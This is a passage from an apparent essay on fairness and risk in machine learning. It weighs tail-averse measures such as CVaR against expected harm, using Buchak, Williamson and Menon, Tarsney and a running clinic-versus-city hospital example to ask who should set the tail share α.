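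*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that, once outcomes are uncertain, this approach can override everyone's preferences and can select options that guarantee a worse distribution. The numbers for f and g illustrate both problems, with CVaR at α = 0.9 as the rank-weighted measure:

- *Unanimity.* Half of the population has a risk of 20 under g and 19.9 under f. Everyone else faces a fair coin between 0 and 10 under f, or a certain 6 under g. If they all judge their own prospects by CVaR at α = 0.9, everyone prefers f. One CVaR over all people and coin results still selects g, by 13.78 to 13.83.
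- *Worse distributions.* In an epidemic, everyone has a risk of 20 under g and 19.9 under f. Otherwise, f gives half of the people 0 and half 10, and g gives everyone 6. By CVaR, f has the better distribution with or without an epidemic, but the combined calculation again selects g.

Buchak's paper considers only distributions without uncertainty, so the objection concerns how to extend the theory. A planner could score the distribution in each possible state and then average the scores. That solves the second problem, but it can still override unanimous preferences. Suppose half the population has a risk of 20 under both rules and the other half share a single coin toss under f. At α = 0.8, the people who share the toss prefer g (6 against 6.25) and nobody else is affected, but the averaged scores favour f (14.38 against 14.75).

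In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects to Buchak's theory from a Rawlsian position, arguing that the veil should express moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that those ideals rule out giving people the information needed to assign equal probabilities. On this view, Buchak's theory may suit some distributive questions but doesn't answer the one Rawls asked.

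### Fairness axioms that lead to coherent measures

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, reach tail aversion without a veil of ignorance. They call a predictor perfectly fair if its average loss is the same in every group, and look for a measure that keeps group losses both low and similar. They propose seven axioms. Five are the coherence axioms in a slightly different form, with convexity in place of subadditivity and a technical condition about limits. The other two are:

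- *Aversity*: if the risks are not all equal, the score is higher than their mean.
- *Law invariance*: the score depends only on the distribution of risks, not on which group has which risk.

Every measure that satisfies all seven is therefore coherent. They defend convexity partly by arguing that, without it, an evaluator could lower the score just by splitting the population into subgroups. It also keeps the training problem convex when the original one is. (They write that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation fails convexity, but it is convex. The axiom it can fail is monotonicity.)

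CVaR satisfies all seven axioms for any α below 1. Williamson and Menon describe it as moving from Harsanyi's average to Rawls's concern for the worst-off group as the tail narrows. The mean satisfies every axiom except aversity. Williamson and Menon consider aversity essential to any measure of fairness, but someone who averages risk denies that equality of risk matters in itself. The axioms are therefore more useful for choosing among tail-averse measures than for persuading someone to adopt one. Williamson and Menon do not claim that their measures are the only legitimate ones.

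Their axioms do not favour a more equal rule if its risk is higher in every context. A rule with a risk of 40 in every context would be perfectly fair by their definition, but monotonicity prevents it from scoring better than h2, whose risk is never above 5.

### Different people or different occasions

How much each of these arguments matters depends on who meets the rare context. A speech recogniser that fails on one accent fails the same people every time, while one that fails in heavy rain occasionally inconveniences all its users. The two contexts could each have a weight of 2% and the same risk.

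The clinic's 2% of Q could consist of people who always go there or of visits spread evenly across everyone. For each case, the table shows CVaR at α = 0.05 across people, calculated after averaging each person's risk over their visits.

| Who uses the clinic | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same 2% of people, every time | 16.6 | 3.2 |
| Everyone, for 2% of their visits | 1.78 | 2.06 |

In the second case, h1 gives every person less harm on average, but CVaR over contexts would choose h2. The argument from repetition is strongest here if each person makes many independent visits. A person who makes only a few visits might still prefer h2 out of caution, but that preference concerns their own prospects.

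When contexts are different people, as at the clinic, repeating the decision does not benefit the individual patient. The expected-utility axioms constrain one person's preferences about risk, but they do not by themselves determine how much one person's harm should count against another's. Applied across people, the independence axiom would mean that the situation of those unaffected by a choice should not influence which option is better. Rank-weighted views reject this because they make the strength of a person's claim depend on how well off others are. A planner who changes plans after learning more still faces the problem of reversal, whoever bears the harm.

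The difference is also a problem for any argument from individual gambles to distributions. Someone who trades one possible future for another bears both the loss and the gain, and Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Buchak replies that individuals may choose their own attitude to risk, but only one weighting is right for trade-offs between people. This would explain what Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve call "the shift", in which people accept more risk for themselves than inequality between others. Buchak cites an experiment by Eric Nord on health outcomes, in which participants weighted the interests of the worst-off about five times as heavily as those of the best-off. Most were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

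If Q represents uncertainty about one context that everyone shares, everyone has the same risk once that context is known. There is then no inequality to penalise under the fairness axioms, so the case for giving the worst contexts extra weight depends on attitudes to risk.

### Stochastic dominance as the main requirement

Tarsney proposes a weaker standard of rationality: a decision-maker must reject an option if another option first-order dominates it. On its own, this standard permits choosing either h1 or h2.

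However, Tarsney proves that uncertainty about other things can make the option with the better expectation dominant. Suppose a decision-maker cares about total harm, including an uncertain amount that does not depend on the rule. Let this background harm have a double-exponential distribution, with a peak in the middle and an exponential tail on each side. If its average distance from the centre is more than about 65 units, h1 is less likely than h2 to exceed any given total. A decision-maker who accepts only stochastic dominance must then choose h1. The background's tails must not thin out too quickly, so with a bell curve of any width, h1 would still be more likely than h2 to exceed very high totals.

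The effect is weaker for rare extremes. For example, one rule might be better than another by 1 unit in almost every context but worse by 500,000 units in one context in a million. The first rule has the lower mean harm, but it becomes dominant only if the background uncertainty reaches about 400,000 units. Tarsney uses this difference to explain why people may decline gambles that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes while still following expected value in ordinary cases.

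For the choice between h1 and h2, this view gives the averager an argument that doesn't need the independence axiom. But it applies most clearly when the decision-maker is uncertain which context will arise and cares about total harm. If 2% of patients are known to use the clinic, the main question is who should bear the harm, and a principle about total harm doesn't address that.

### Who should set the tail share

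A tail share α is easier to debate when it is expressed as how much more one person's harm counts than another's. In the running example, when α is above 0.02, CVaR counts a unit of harm to a clinic patient 0.98 ÷ (α − 0.02) times as much as a unit of harm to a city patient.

| Tail share α | Weight of a clinic patient relative to a city patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | about 5 |
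| 0.05 | about 33 |
| 0.02 | no weight for city patients |

A weight of 5 resembles the result Buchak cites from Nord, although Nord's participants compared the worst-off with the best-off in a different setting. The conventional 5% tail implies a much more extreme weighting.

In machine learning, engineers usually set the parameter, as Dentcheva and Tian did at each level of their measure. Williamson and Menon treat α as something to tune, and in their experiments narrowing the tail reduced both accuracy and unfairness between groups. Engineers know best what is lost at each setting, but this does not entitle them to decide how much one group should give up for another. They could report the results for several settings and leave the choice to someone accountable for it.

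Another answer is to let the people affected decide. This works well when each person gets both the benefits and the harms, and models that take α as an input make it practical. If one rule must apply to everyone, city patients are better off with a large α and clinic patients with a small one, so a vote would favour the city by 98 to 2. Buchak argues that most people's willingness to accept a risk does not justify imposing it on a sizeable minority who would not accept it.

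Buchak answers that whoever decides should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. A critic can reply that the shoulder example makes caution look easier to justify than it is, because the same person loses the chance of relief and avoids the pain. At the hospitals, caution on behalf of clinic patients leaves city patients worse off. Buchak can answer that choosing h1 leaves clinic patients worse off, and that a clinic patient who faces 35 extra units has a stronger complaint than a city patient who faces 1. The critic can point out that there are 49 city patients for each clinic patient, so the city patients' complaints add up to more.

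A public body such as a health regulator could hear both complaints and publish the ratio it used. Its members would not need to agree on an exact ratio to choose between h1 and h2. Those who wanted to count clinic patients' harm twice as much, or thirty times as much, would choose h2. Only those who wanted a ratio below 1.4 would choose h1.
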